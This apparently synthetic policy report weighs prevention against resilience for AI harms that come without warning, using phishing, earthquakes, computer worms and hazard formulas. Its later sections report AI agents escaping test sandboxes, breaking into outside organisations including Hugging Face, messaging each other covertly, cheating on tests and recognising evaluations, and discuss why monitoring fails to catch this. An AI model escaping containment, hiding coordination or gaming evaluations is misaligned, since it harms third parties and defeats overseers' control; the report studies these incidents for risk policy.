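# Dividing effort between resilience and prevention when some AI risks give no warning

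## What are the choices, and what does "undetectable in advance" mean?

Governments, companies and foundations concerned about harm from AI have limited money, staff and political attention. They can use these to prevent harmful events, or to help society absorb the damage and recover. Much of the argument over AI policy is about how to divide resources between the two, and a good part of that argument depends on how much warning there will be before the worst harms.

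Some harms give plenty of warning. Phishing is the use of fake messages and websites to steal passwords and money, and the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, counts the fake sites every month. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) gives 325,934 for April 2026, 317,940 for May and 425,808 for June, the highest month since April 2023. The rise is uneven, and the count is imperfect because some mail systems stop users from forwarding suspicious messages to the people who do the counting. The figures also include phishing done without AI. Still, a bank that looks at them in July can warn customers or retrain a filter in August. It can also see which targets criminals have moved to. One member company found that webmail and other online software accounts rose from 20 to 29.1 percent of attacks in a single quarter, while telecom companies fell from 33 to 4.2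 percent.

Now suppose that a small group uses an AI system to help design a contagious virus, tells nobody, and releases it. There is no monthly count to watch, so the first sign is the outbreak itself. By the time doctors recognise the illness, the virus is in several countries and no policy can undo the release. In this report, the *unwarned tail* means the severe outcomes that give no usable signal before they become irreversible. The question is how much effort to devote to them, given that most harms may look more like phishing.

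### Four kinds of measure

*Prevention* means lowering the chance that a harmful event starts. In the virus case, that could mean training AI models to refuse requests about pathogens, or having firms that make DNA to order check what their customers ask for. *Nonproliferation* is prevention that limits who can build, obtain or run dangerous AI capabilities. Examples include export controls on chips and a ban on open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the trained parameters and can't recall them afterwards.

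*Adaptive response* is what people do after they detect a harm or a warning sign, such as tracing contacts once the first patients turn up. *Standing resilience* means defences already in place that limit the damage whether or not anyone saw the event coming. For example, good ventilation in a school slows the spread of an airborne virus even before anyone has heard of it.

Writers on AI policy often use "resilience" for both adaptive response and standing resilience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes one pillar of risk management as work to "identify, resist, absorb, recover, and adapt to emerging AI risks", and recommends it particularly where prevention is difficult. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, define resilience as a system's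 capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Of these, only adapting requires notice. Their examples include better software patching and early warning systems, but also screening synthetic biology orders and tracking access to dangerous materials, which count as prevention under the definitions above.

The loose usage does little damage for a harm like phishing, because every measure on the list helps. But some of those measures don't work against an event that gives no signal, so it matters a great deal which ones received the money.

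### Marchant and Stevens's scheme

Some of this vocabulary comes from *Resilience* (Marchant and Stevens, 2017), a law review article about new technologies in general. It sorts the ways of governing a technology by whether a measure applies before harm (*ex ante*) or after it (*ex post*), and by whether the measure is permissive or prohibitive. The article gives an example of where each of the four resulting approaches should take the lead.

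| | Permissive | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm | Risk analysis (a new chemical) | Precaution (genetic modification of a flu virus) |
| After harm | Resilience (artificial intelligence) | Liability (an accident with an autonomous car) |

Risk analysis means estimating a danger from the available science and then reducing it to an acceptable level. It works well for ordinary chemicals, which laboratories can test on cells and animals. It works poorly when data are scarce, because the estimates then depend mostly on assumptions. For dioxins and furans, two families of toxic compounds, estimates from the same experiments can differ 1,600-fold. Precaution means holding back a technology until someone has shown it to be safe. Marchant and Stevens object mainly that this usually ignores the harm of going without the technology.

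Liability makes those who cause harm pay for it afterwards. It deters carelessness, but the victim must be able to prove the cause and the defendant must still have money. For a person with lung damage from carbon nanotubes, neither condition would probably be met, since many firms use the material and the illness may take decades to appear.

Their simplest definition of resilience is "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They say it involves two abilities, which for a power company in a storm are limiting how many homes lose electricity and restoring it quickly to those that do. They also divide the tools of resilience into procedural ones, such as periodic review and monitoring after a product goes on sale, and substantive ones, such as stockpiles, redundant systems and kill switches. This division is similar to the one between adaptive response and standing resilience, but substantive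 tools can belong to either of those categories. A redundant system can take over by itself, while a kill switch does nothing until somebody notices a problem and presses it. A stockpile of antibiotics has elements of both, since the drugs are in the warehouse beforehand but someone has to recognise the outbreak before handing them out.

Marchant and Stevens put AI under resilience in the table because, in 2017, they judged the dangers of superintelligence too "diffuse and distant" to justify giving up the benefits. They put the flu virus under precaution because its escape could be catastrophic and irreversible, and they accept as a general rule that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely risks are of that kind. But an AI model that could help someone modify a flu virus belongs under both resilience and precaution. They advise mixing the tools according to the context and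 the stakes, and their own law school, ASU Law, adds in a summary that resilience "cannot and should not replace" the before-the-fact approaches entirely. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much of each approach to use.

### The case for putting resilience first

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, leave the proportions much less open. They want policymakers to make resilience the overarching approach to catastrophic AI risk. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, giving people and institutions time to learn. They agree with Marchant and Stevens that before-the-fact approaches suit AI poorly, because the risks are so hard to ascertain before anyone deploys the system.

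The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis, so during testing it was in effect flagging cases that doctors had already recognized.

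For Narayanan and Kapoor, resilience means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage, rather than waiting to see what happens. Their proposals include early warning systems and defences against risks already identified. They reject nonproliferation, which they consider unenforceable and brittle, and they distrust the probability estimates that others use to argue for it.

Some sudden harms remain a problem for this strategy. The sepsis tool did badly in real wards, but outside researchers measured how badly, and hospitals could change course. That kind of correction requires a first failure that people can see and a society still able to act on it. If an extreme harm comes without warning, the first failure may cause the whole loss. The resilience argument starts from the premise that nobody can ascertain the risks of an AI system before deployment, but that premise also means nobody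 can promise that the bad ones will start small.

The journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI is abnormal because its risks can be unknown even to its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such action has serious drawbacks, and that resilience improves the ability to respond and recover regardless of when or where a risk arises. Their reply is a strong argument for standing resilience but a weaker one for adaptive response, which cannot begin until someone notices a problem.

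### Four things that "undetectable" can mean

In *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, Aven (2015) defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to a person's knowledge and beliefs, so the same event can surprise one person and not another. People who call an AI risk "undetectable in advance" may mean any of four situations, and the remedies differ.

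Sometimes nobody has imagined the hazard. Marchant and Stevens mention that conventional risk analysis did not predict the danger to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. No test would have caught the danger, since nobody knew what to test for. Open-ended research and broad monitoring are the main hope for finding such hazards. Even an unimagined hazard can develop slowly, and the ozone damage built up slowly enough for scientists to find it and for governments to phase the chemicals out.

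In other cases, people have imagined the hazard but their tests miss it. Epic, for example, knew that a sepsis tool might miss sepsis. The problem may be worse for general-purpose AI. The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries. According to one summary of it, CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, evaluations before deployment do not always predict how a system behaves in the real world. Another summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), adds that models are learning to distinguish safety evaluations from actual deployment. Ordinary flaws in a test cause random errors, but a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test produces reassuring results where they are least deserved, and more testing of the same sort will not help.

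A danger can also be plain to a few insiders and invisible to everyone else, which Aven calls "unknown knowns". AI developers often keep key information proprietary, as CADE also reports, so a company's staff may know of a dangerous capability months before any regulator does. The group with the virus is an extreme case, since its members know everything. This looks like the most tractable of the four situations, at least where the insiders are company employees and not conspirators, because disclosure rules or whistleblower protections can get the information to people who would act on it.

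Finally, people may see the event clearly but too late to stop it. This depends on the *escalation time*, the time from the start of a harmful process to the point where nobody can reverse it. If the escalation time is an hour and a government needs a week to decide, even a clear signal is useless. In the Flash Crash of 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes, and the fall was visible on every trading screen. Automated trading probably played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the crash as a case where regulation followed, in the form of new circuit breakers, which halt trading under conditions decided beforehand. The market recovered, though, and regulators had time to learn from the crash.

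All four differ from plain neglect. Aven's black swans include events that analysts list and then dismiss as too improbable to plan for, such as the tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011. Better detection would not have helped much there, because someone had already thought of the danger but given it too little weight.

### Earthquakes and building codes

Prevention is not the only way to reduce the harm from a disaster that no one sees coming, as earthquakes show. Scientists at the US Geological Survey (USGS) say that nobody has ever predicted the date, place and magnitude of a major earthquake, and that they do not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future. They can only calculate the chance of one in a given area over a number of years. Nobody can prevent earthquakes either, but some countries survive them far better than others.

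On 12 January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Port-au-Prince, Haiti. Six weeks later, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake hit Chile, releasing roughly 500 times as much energy. Florida International University's *The 2010 Haitian earthquake aftermath* puts the death tolls at 222,570 in Haiti and 562 in Chile. *Building codes saves lives*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), attributes much of Chile's lower toll to its strict building codes. In Port-au-Prince, around 70 percent of homes and buildings collapsed.

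Comparing Chile with Haiti somewhat overstates the effect of building codes. Haiti's earthquake was closer to the surface, and the larger magnitude of Chile's spread the shaking over a wider area without necessarily making it more intense, as an expert explains in Scientific American's *Why Chile fared better than Haiti*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Are Chile's building codes getting too much credit?* adds that Chileans would have built better than Haitians even without the codes, and that their society enforces the codes it has. Chile also suffered $32.7 billion in damage in 2015 dollars, almost four times Haiti's. Even so, sound buildings very probably saved lives, and the USGS accordingly concentrates on safer structures rather than short-term prediction, according to the American Geosciences Institute's *Can earthquakes be predicted?*

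So a society may be able to recover from a danger that it can't detect in advance or prevent, and for a danger like that the money should go to standing resilience. But two features of the Chilean case may not carry over to AI. Engineers knew what kind of event to build for, though not when it would happen. Chile had also survived an earlier disaster, the magnitude 9.5 earthquake of 1960, and UNDRR describes its codes as the legacy of that earthquake. A society would not get the chance to write such rules after a catastrophe from which it could not recover.

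Lack of warning rules out adaptive response before the damage begins, but it doesn't settle the choice between prevention and standing resilience, because both can work without warning. A lock on a laboratory freezer and a reinforced wall work even if nobody expects a theft or an earthquake. The choice depends on whether people can stop the event at its source and whether they could recover from it afterwards. Resilience makes more sense for earthquakes, which people can't stop. For the modified flu virus, Marchant and Stevens chose prevention, since people can decline to do the experiment and might never undo the virus's escape. A hazard that nobody has imagined is harder to prevent or prepare for, because nobody knows what to secure or reinforce. People can still build general capacity that helps in almost any disaster, such as spare hospital beds and backup power.

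## When can society adapt in time, and when can it not?

Society can adapt only to problems that leave people time to act. Computer security is the best evidence that many problems do. Criminals, spies and teenagers have attacked the internet for almost forty years, often with new methods, and defenders have adapted well enough that people still bank online.

### Worms, fuzzers and patches

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the first one to get wide press coverage. The same year, a group at Carnegie Mellon University became the first to call itself a computer emergency response team. Worse worms followed, including Code Red, which infected almost 360,000 machines within fourteen hours in July 2001. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, cites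 an estimate that recovering from Code Red and its variants cost more than $2.6 billion.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that better defences beat computer worms, without restrictions on access to computers. Software companies paid bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws), hardened browsers and operating systems, tested their code automatically and got better at patching. For years, they have also had fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with random or malformed input to make it fail, which find flaws on a scale that no human could match. Anyone could download a fuzzer, including attackers, but defenders could get more out of them because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan question whether language models call for extraordinary restrictions, given that society has already absorbed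 a jump from human to far-superhuman flaw-finding.

They admit that these transitions were "not smooth or painless". For a while attackers had a complete advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They concede that government action could plausibly have prevented some of that harm, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. Their claim is about where the process ends up, and they treat the losses along the way as acceptable. That is a reasonable way to judge a harm from which most victims recover.

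Defenders have become faster at detecting intruders. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found that the median time intruders spend inside a network before anyone notices them fell from 146 days in 2015 to 14 in 2025, as SecurityWeek reports, although it was 10 in 2023. For espionage the median is still 122 days, according to Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*. Attackers have become faster too. In 2018 they first exploited a flaw 63 days after a patch was released, on average, but by 2025 they did so 7 days before, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The average covers only flaws that attackers used, but for those flaws, installing patches promptly is often not enough.

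In 2026, AI has put the system under more strain, mostly by finding flaws faster than people can fix them. The year's count of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, according to Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026). One example of the bottleneck is Project Glasswing, through which the AI company Anthropic lets security researchers use its models to hunt for flaws. In early November, the project's public ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck. The ledger probably misses some fixes, since VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. Checking is also slow, and by October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's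 Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

The volunteers and small teams who maintain free software feel this most. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. Only about one report in ten over the past year led to a published flaw, but somebody had to read and answer the other nine too, according to a project member in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. The developers of curl, a popular tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty this year after a flood of poor reports, and Google stopped taking new submissions to its open-source bounty on 1 October, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

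People are adapting to this too. The US government launched a programme called Gold Eagle in July to collect and patch flaws faster, and industry announced at least five projects and coalitions within two months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Hendrix and Faler mention November outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, which suggest that rushed patches are breaking things. Still, attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. So far adaptation seems to be working here, though it looks expensive and disruptive.

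Adapting after attacks has been able to work for internet security because the internet survived every one. Each worm left behind a network worth repairing and engineers who could study what had happened and prepare for the next attack. This record is much weaker evidence about a harm that leaves no chance to recover and adapt.

### The timing condition

Within a single round, adaptive response can prevent the irreversible outcome only if

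**detection time + reaction time < escalation time**

Detection time runs from the start of the harmful process until someone who can act knows about it. Reaction time runs from then until the countermeasure takes effect. Escalation time, as before, ends when nobody can reverse the process.

Suppose a health ministry needs 10 days to detect an outbreak and another 15 to react. If the outbreak becomes impossible to contain after 30 days, the ministry succeeds with 5 days to spare. If that happens after 5 days, the ministry is 20 days late, and even with instant detection it would be 10 days late. Better surveillance can help a lot when the ministry would otherwise be slightly too late, but it can't stop the 5-day outbreak unless the reaction also takes less than 5 days.

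Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated how quickly defenders would have to respond to a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine trying ten random addresses a second. The response times include detection. If defenders block traffic from machines they know to be infected, they have to do it within 20 minutes of each infection to keep the worm from infecting more than 1 percent of the vulnerable machines in a day. If they can recognise the worm's code and block that, they have about two hours, because the first infection gives them enough information to stop all the others. But if the worm tries 1,000 addresses a second, those two hours shrink to about two minutes.

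Those deadlines assume that every machine takes part in the defence. In a more realistic scenario, only the 100 best-connected networks filter traffic, and they miss just 0.3 percent of the paths between machines. A worm trying 100 addresses a second still reaches at least 18 percent of its targets, however fast the filters react. So the response has to reach nearly everyone as well as meet the deadline. This also matters in a pandemic, where one country's quick reaction may do little about an outbreak in a neighbouring country.

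The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, started spreading on 25 January 2003, and the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. Many sites were blocking its traffic within an hour, which was quick for a human response. This relieved the congested networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. The study concludes that defences against such worms have to be automatic, because system administrators cannot respond in time.

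Slammer was still a recoverable disaster. It knocked out cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights, but it carried no code to destroy data. It was also avoidable, because Microsoft had offered a patch for the flaw since 2002. Adaptive response was hopeless that Saturday morning, but standing resilience worked, because a patched machine was safe whether or not its owner was awake.

The same race arises with AI agents, systems that take actions such as placing trades or editing code. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two US Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, model it mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In one of their examples, which uses made-up but plausible numbers, a trading agent starts drifting towards its borrowing limit and will reach it in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks ten times a second needs about 3.5 seconds to detect the problem,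 and the brake takes another twentieth of a second, which leaves about 16 seconds to spare. A monitor that checks every 30 seconds is too slow, however accurate each check is.

Applying the condition to averages is risky. If nine outbreaks in ten take 30 days to get out of control and the tenth takes 5, the average is 27.5 days. A ministry that needs 25 days to respond meets the condition on average, but it will be too late for one outbreak in ten. If the fast outbreaks are also the deadly ones, they may account for most of the expected harm.

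### When the escalation time is zero

If a harm escalates instantly, no response can be quick enough, and if the loss is also permanent, society gets no second chance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterwards, where an existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

What remains is the chance that the event happens at all. Suppose this chance is the same at every moment, with a hazard of *h* per year. The chance of getting through a short stretch of time *dt* is then 1 − *h·dt*. Multiplying these chances together over *T* years gives exp(−*hT*), so the probability that the event happens at some point is

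**P = 1 − exp(−*hT*)**

With a hazard of 0.5 percent a year over 20 years, *hT* is 0.1 and the probability of the event is 9.5 percent. The formula doesn't include anything people do after the event starts.

| Policy over 20 years | Hazard per year | Chance of the event |
|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Faster detection and reaction | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Prevention that halves the hazard for 5 years and then lapses | 0.25%, then 0.5% | 8.4% |
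| Prevention that halves the hazard throughout | 0.25% | 4.9% |

Even a small annual hazard adds up if it lasts. At 0.5 percent a year, the chance over a century is 39 percent. The result depends heavily on the annual hazard, *h*, which nobody has measured for AI. If *h* were 0.001 percent, the chance over 20 years would be 0.02 percent, and the danger would be much less pressing.

Nagaraj and Lee study irreversible events caused by AI agents, such as sending a payment or deleting a production database. They prove that the probability of at least one such event is the same under every policy of watching the agent and stepping in while it runs. Adding monitors, making alarms more sensitive or checking more often doesn't lower it. Only structural measures taken beforehand do, by putting the dangerous action out of the agent's reach. Trading firms, they say, already block oversized orders with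 a hard limit at the gateway to the exchange, because monitoring afterwards cannot undo a completed trade.

The proof is short because it relies mostly on one assumption. Nagaraj and Lee assume that the catastrophe takes no time at all and that its hazard depends only on which actions the agent can take, not on what the monitors do, so monitoring could hardly matter. In their simulation, the probability also stays flat whatever the monitors do, but, as they note, this was guaranteed because the simulation draws the timing of the catastrophe independently of the monitors. The result is useful for spelling out the conditions under which monitoring can't help. For reversible harms, Nagaraj and Lee find monitoring decisive.

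### How much of this applies to real events?

Real pandemics and cyberattacks take time to unfold. Once a contagious virus is loose in several countries, nobody can undo its release, but most of the eventual deaths may still lie ahead, and isolating patients can prevent some of them. Nagaraj and Lee accept that if there is an interval between the start of an event and the moment it becomes irrevocable, a response can sometimes come in time, and does so more often as the interval grows past the time needed to detect and react.

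They also favour creating such an interval, for example with a delay before payments settle or a step where someone has to confirm an action. They count these delays as prevention because someone has to build them in beforehand, even though they may work by giving a human time to say no. The classification is defensible, but it makes "only prevention works" a weaker claim than it sounds, because some of what they call prevention makes monitoring useful again.

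The escalation time also depends on when we start counting. Releasing a virus may take a second, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how that is hard to get from a text. Measured from the first purchase, the escalation time might be months. This helps only if somebody is monitoring the purchases. If a group hides its work well, the detection time grows along with the escalation time, so the extra months give society no more time to respond.

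Another assumption is that nothing reveals the danger before the catastrophe, though often something might. A *warning shot* is a smaller incident that reveals a danger before its worst form occurs, which lets people lower the hazard for the remaining years. Suppose the hazard is again 0.5 percent a year, and a warning shot after five years persuades governments to halve it. The chance of catastrophe over the 20 years is then 6.1 percent, compared with 4.9 percent if they had acted at the start and 9.5 percent if they had never acted. Waiting for evidence therefore adds 1.2 percentage points to the risk, which might be acceptable if early action is very expensive or likely to aim at the wrong target. But these figures hold only if the warning shot occurs before the catastrophe and governments respond to it effectively.

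Some institutions could make warning shots more useful by helping society learn as much as possible from events it survives. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes rules for deciding which AI incidents deserve international attention. Under these rules, a near miss that reveals a systemic risk triggers an alert even if it did no serious damage. Some incidents, such as the theft of a model's trained parameters or a developer's loss of control over its system, go straight to the highest category even without confirmed harm.

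Monitoring can also lower the hazard itself when the danger comes from people. A camera may deter a burglar even if the police always arrive too late. Nagaraj and Lee assume that monitoring has no such effect, which is reasonable for an AI agent that deletes a database by accident but less reasonable for someone who is planning an attack and fears prison. Deterrence works before the event, though, so it is another form of prevention.

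Dropping the assumption of a constant hazard changes the result much less. If the hazard rises or falls over time for reasons that monitoring doesn't affect, the probability depends on the total hazard over the period. A hazard that climbs steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 percent a year over 20 years gives the same 9.5 percent probability as a constant hazard of 0.5 percent a year.

The assumption that a loss would be completely irreversible deserves the most suspicion. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone who claims that a loss would be permanent must explain why the realistic routes to recovery would stay closed, and showing severe disruption isn't enough. For losses that follow a catastrophe, the paper separates the chance that the catastrophe happens from the chance that it then becomes permanent. Adaptive response and standing resilience can both lower the chance of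 permanence, even where they come too late to prevent the catastrophe.

Some effects of an incident may be reversible when others are not. The proposed incident rules have separate criteria for whether people can contain an incident, regain control of the system, restore its technical state and repair the effects on society. A city might restore its power grid within a week, but it couldn't bring back patients who died during the outage. Planners also can't take recovery for granted against an intelligent opponent. Kutscher reports that ransomware gangs, who lock up a victim's data and demand payment, now attack the backups too, so that the victim can't rebuild without paying.

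Standing resilience can reduce the loss even from an instant event, as Chile's buildings did in 2010. The formula for P leaves this out because P is only the probability that the event happens, not how bad it is. Suppose the event would cause 100 units of damage. With an annual hazard of 0.5 percent, the expected loss from a first event over 20 years is 9.5 units. Prevention that halves the hazard reduces this to 4.9, and standing resilience that halves the damage reduces it to 4.8. The two are almost equally good, so the choice between them would depend on cost. Nagaraj and Lee say in their preface that limits on how far the damage spreads do nothing for the shared, irreversible part of the risk. Their result about probability doesn't establish that, and it is false for hazards like earthquakes.

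If the reaction alone takes longer than the escalation, better detection cannot stop the harm from becoming irreversible, no matter how much anyone spends on it. This is true even when the event isn't instantaneous, for example when the reaction takes 15 days and the escalation takes 5. People can still prepare a faster reaction, as stock exchanges do with automatic trading halts, but that option disappears as the escalation time approaches zero. Standing resilience, meaning defences already in place, remains useful as long as it can save something. If the loss would be total whatever the defences, the only way to reduce the expected loss is to lower the hazard before the event occurs. Governments can wait for a warning shot before doing that, but they may not get one, and they face the full hazard while they wait.

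## Which AI risks could arrive without warning, and what is the evidence?

Whether a warning comes first depends a lot on the kind of danger. Four dangers are serious candidates for causing a catastrophe without warning: biological misuse, a cyberattack on shared infrastructure, loss of control over an advanced AI system, and a secret jump in capability inside a developer. Each would normally produce some signal beforehand that somebody was in a position to see. The harm arrives without usable warning only if those people miss the signal, misread it or keep it to themselves. In 2026 people missed, misread and withheld such signals, so far without catastrophic results.

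### Biological misuse

People who plan a biological attack normally leave traces before anyone falls ill. They have to buy equipment and order DNA, which suppliers might notice. If they ask a commercial AI model for help, the company that runs it might notice too. But each supplier or company sees only part of the plan, and most parts look like ordinary biology. If the attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer doesn't see their requests.

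Secret biological attacks were possible long before AI, but AI may change how many people could carry one out. Developers test for this before they release a model, and the results have been inconclusive. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the International AI Safety Report. This is weak evidence that the models provide such help, because a company that had run too few tests would also be unable to rule it out.

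Two experiments published in February 2026 measured the help directly, and they seem at first to disagree. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Some could use several AI models, while others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores, though the comparison slightly favors the novices because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was fairly small, with 57 participants.

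Results in the laboratory were very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the leading models of the time, without the usual safety filters. Of the 77 people with models, 4 finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. The models often suggested the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

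So the models of 2025 were much better at helping people answer questions about biology than at helping them do it. This is less reassuring than the headline result suggests, because the trial had only nine successes in total, too few to detect a modest effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The people with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and someone with more than eight weeks might have finished.

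Tests like these can also miss capabilities a model already has. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. A more skilled user or better prompting could get more of that help after release, without any change to the model. A test with typical novices therefore represents them fairly but may understate what the most determined user could do.

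Even a perfect test would detect only a capability, not a particular group's plan to attack. Testing also takes time. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, after developers had moved on to newer models. A government that waited for a clear positive result from such a trial would get it at least half a year after the models' public release.

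### Cyberattack on shared infrastructure

Power grids, water systems, payment networks and widely used software all serve many people at once, so one successful attack could hurt a whole country. The general danger is well publicised. In late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached what it calls a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI planned to limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

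But a water company that has received a general warning may still not know that an intruder is already in its network. It normally finds out when its own staff notice an alert or odd behaviour, which they may well miss. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that should have been sealed off from the internet. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three had not detected anything until Anthropic told them. The models had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Three organisations is a tiny sample, but the result is consistent with Mandiant's finding that spies typically spend about four months inside a network before anyone spots them. An attacker could use that time to prepare strikes on many targets at once, and the public would notice nothing until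 the power went out.

It is much less clear that such an attack would be irreversible. No known cyberattack has done permanent damage to a whole country. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, and utilities restored it within hours. An attack belongs in the unwarned tail only if it does damage that people can't repair, for example by keeping hospitals without power for weeks. Spare parts and manual controls could shorten such an outage.

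### Loss of control over an advanced system

Loss of control means an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it, and they cannot stop it or undo what it has done. The first sign would usually be misbehaviour during training or testing. The developer's staff would see it in records that nobody outside the company can read.

General warnings appeared in early 2026. In February and March, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected the robustness they could plausibly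 achieve to increase substantially within months. In April, Anthropic described a test in which it told its model Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from a closed environment. The model succeeded, and the researcher in charge found out from an unexpected email, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026).

The most serious incident so far came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and many looked for ways to cheat. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

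| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them |
| Late May | An internal team notices some of the messages, and also agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service; the security team repairs it, but agents get back onto the internet |
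| 11 July | Agents start running their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and informs the public |

OpenAI had many signals in this case. Some of its staff saw the unauthorised messages and internet use about seven weeks before the company began to stop the tests, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this activity was. They treated the outage as a security problem, fixed it and let the tests resume. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The alert that led to action came 68 days after the first message, so a harm that escalated faster would have been over before anyone stepped in.

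The damage was limited. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. The agents were trying to do well on a test, not to seize power. The incident is still worrying evidence about how well a company notices misbehaviour, because OpenAI is one of the best-funded AI developers in the world and was running a test designed to find dangerous abilities.

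Anthropic then searched its own records, and the results suggest that the delay at OpenAI was not an isolated case. It reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found the three break-ins that it disclosed in July, the earliest from April. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. The January break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic found it only after OpenAI's incident had become public and companies had started looking for similar cases.

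Anthropic had audited its models before release, but that auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. Models also sometimes recognise when they are being tested. When Anthropic later simulated the worst of the four incidents, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent.

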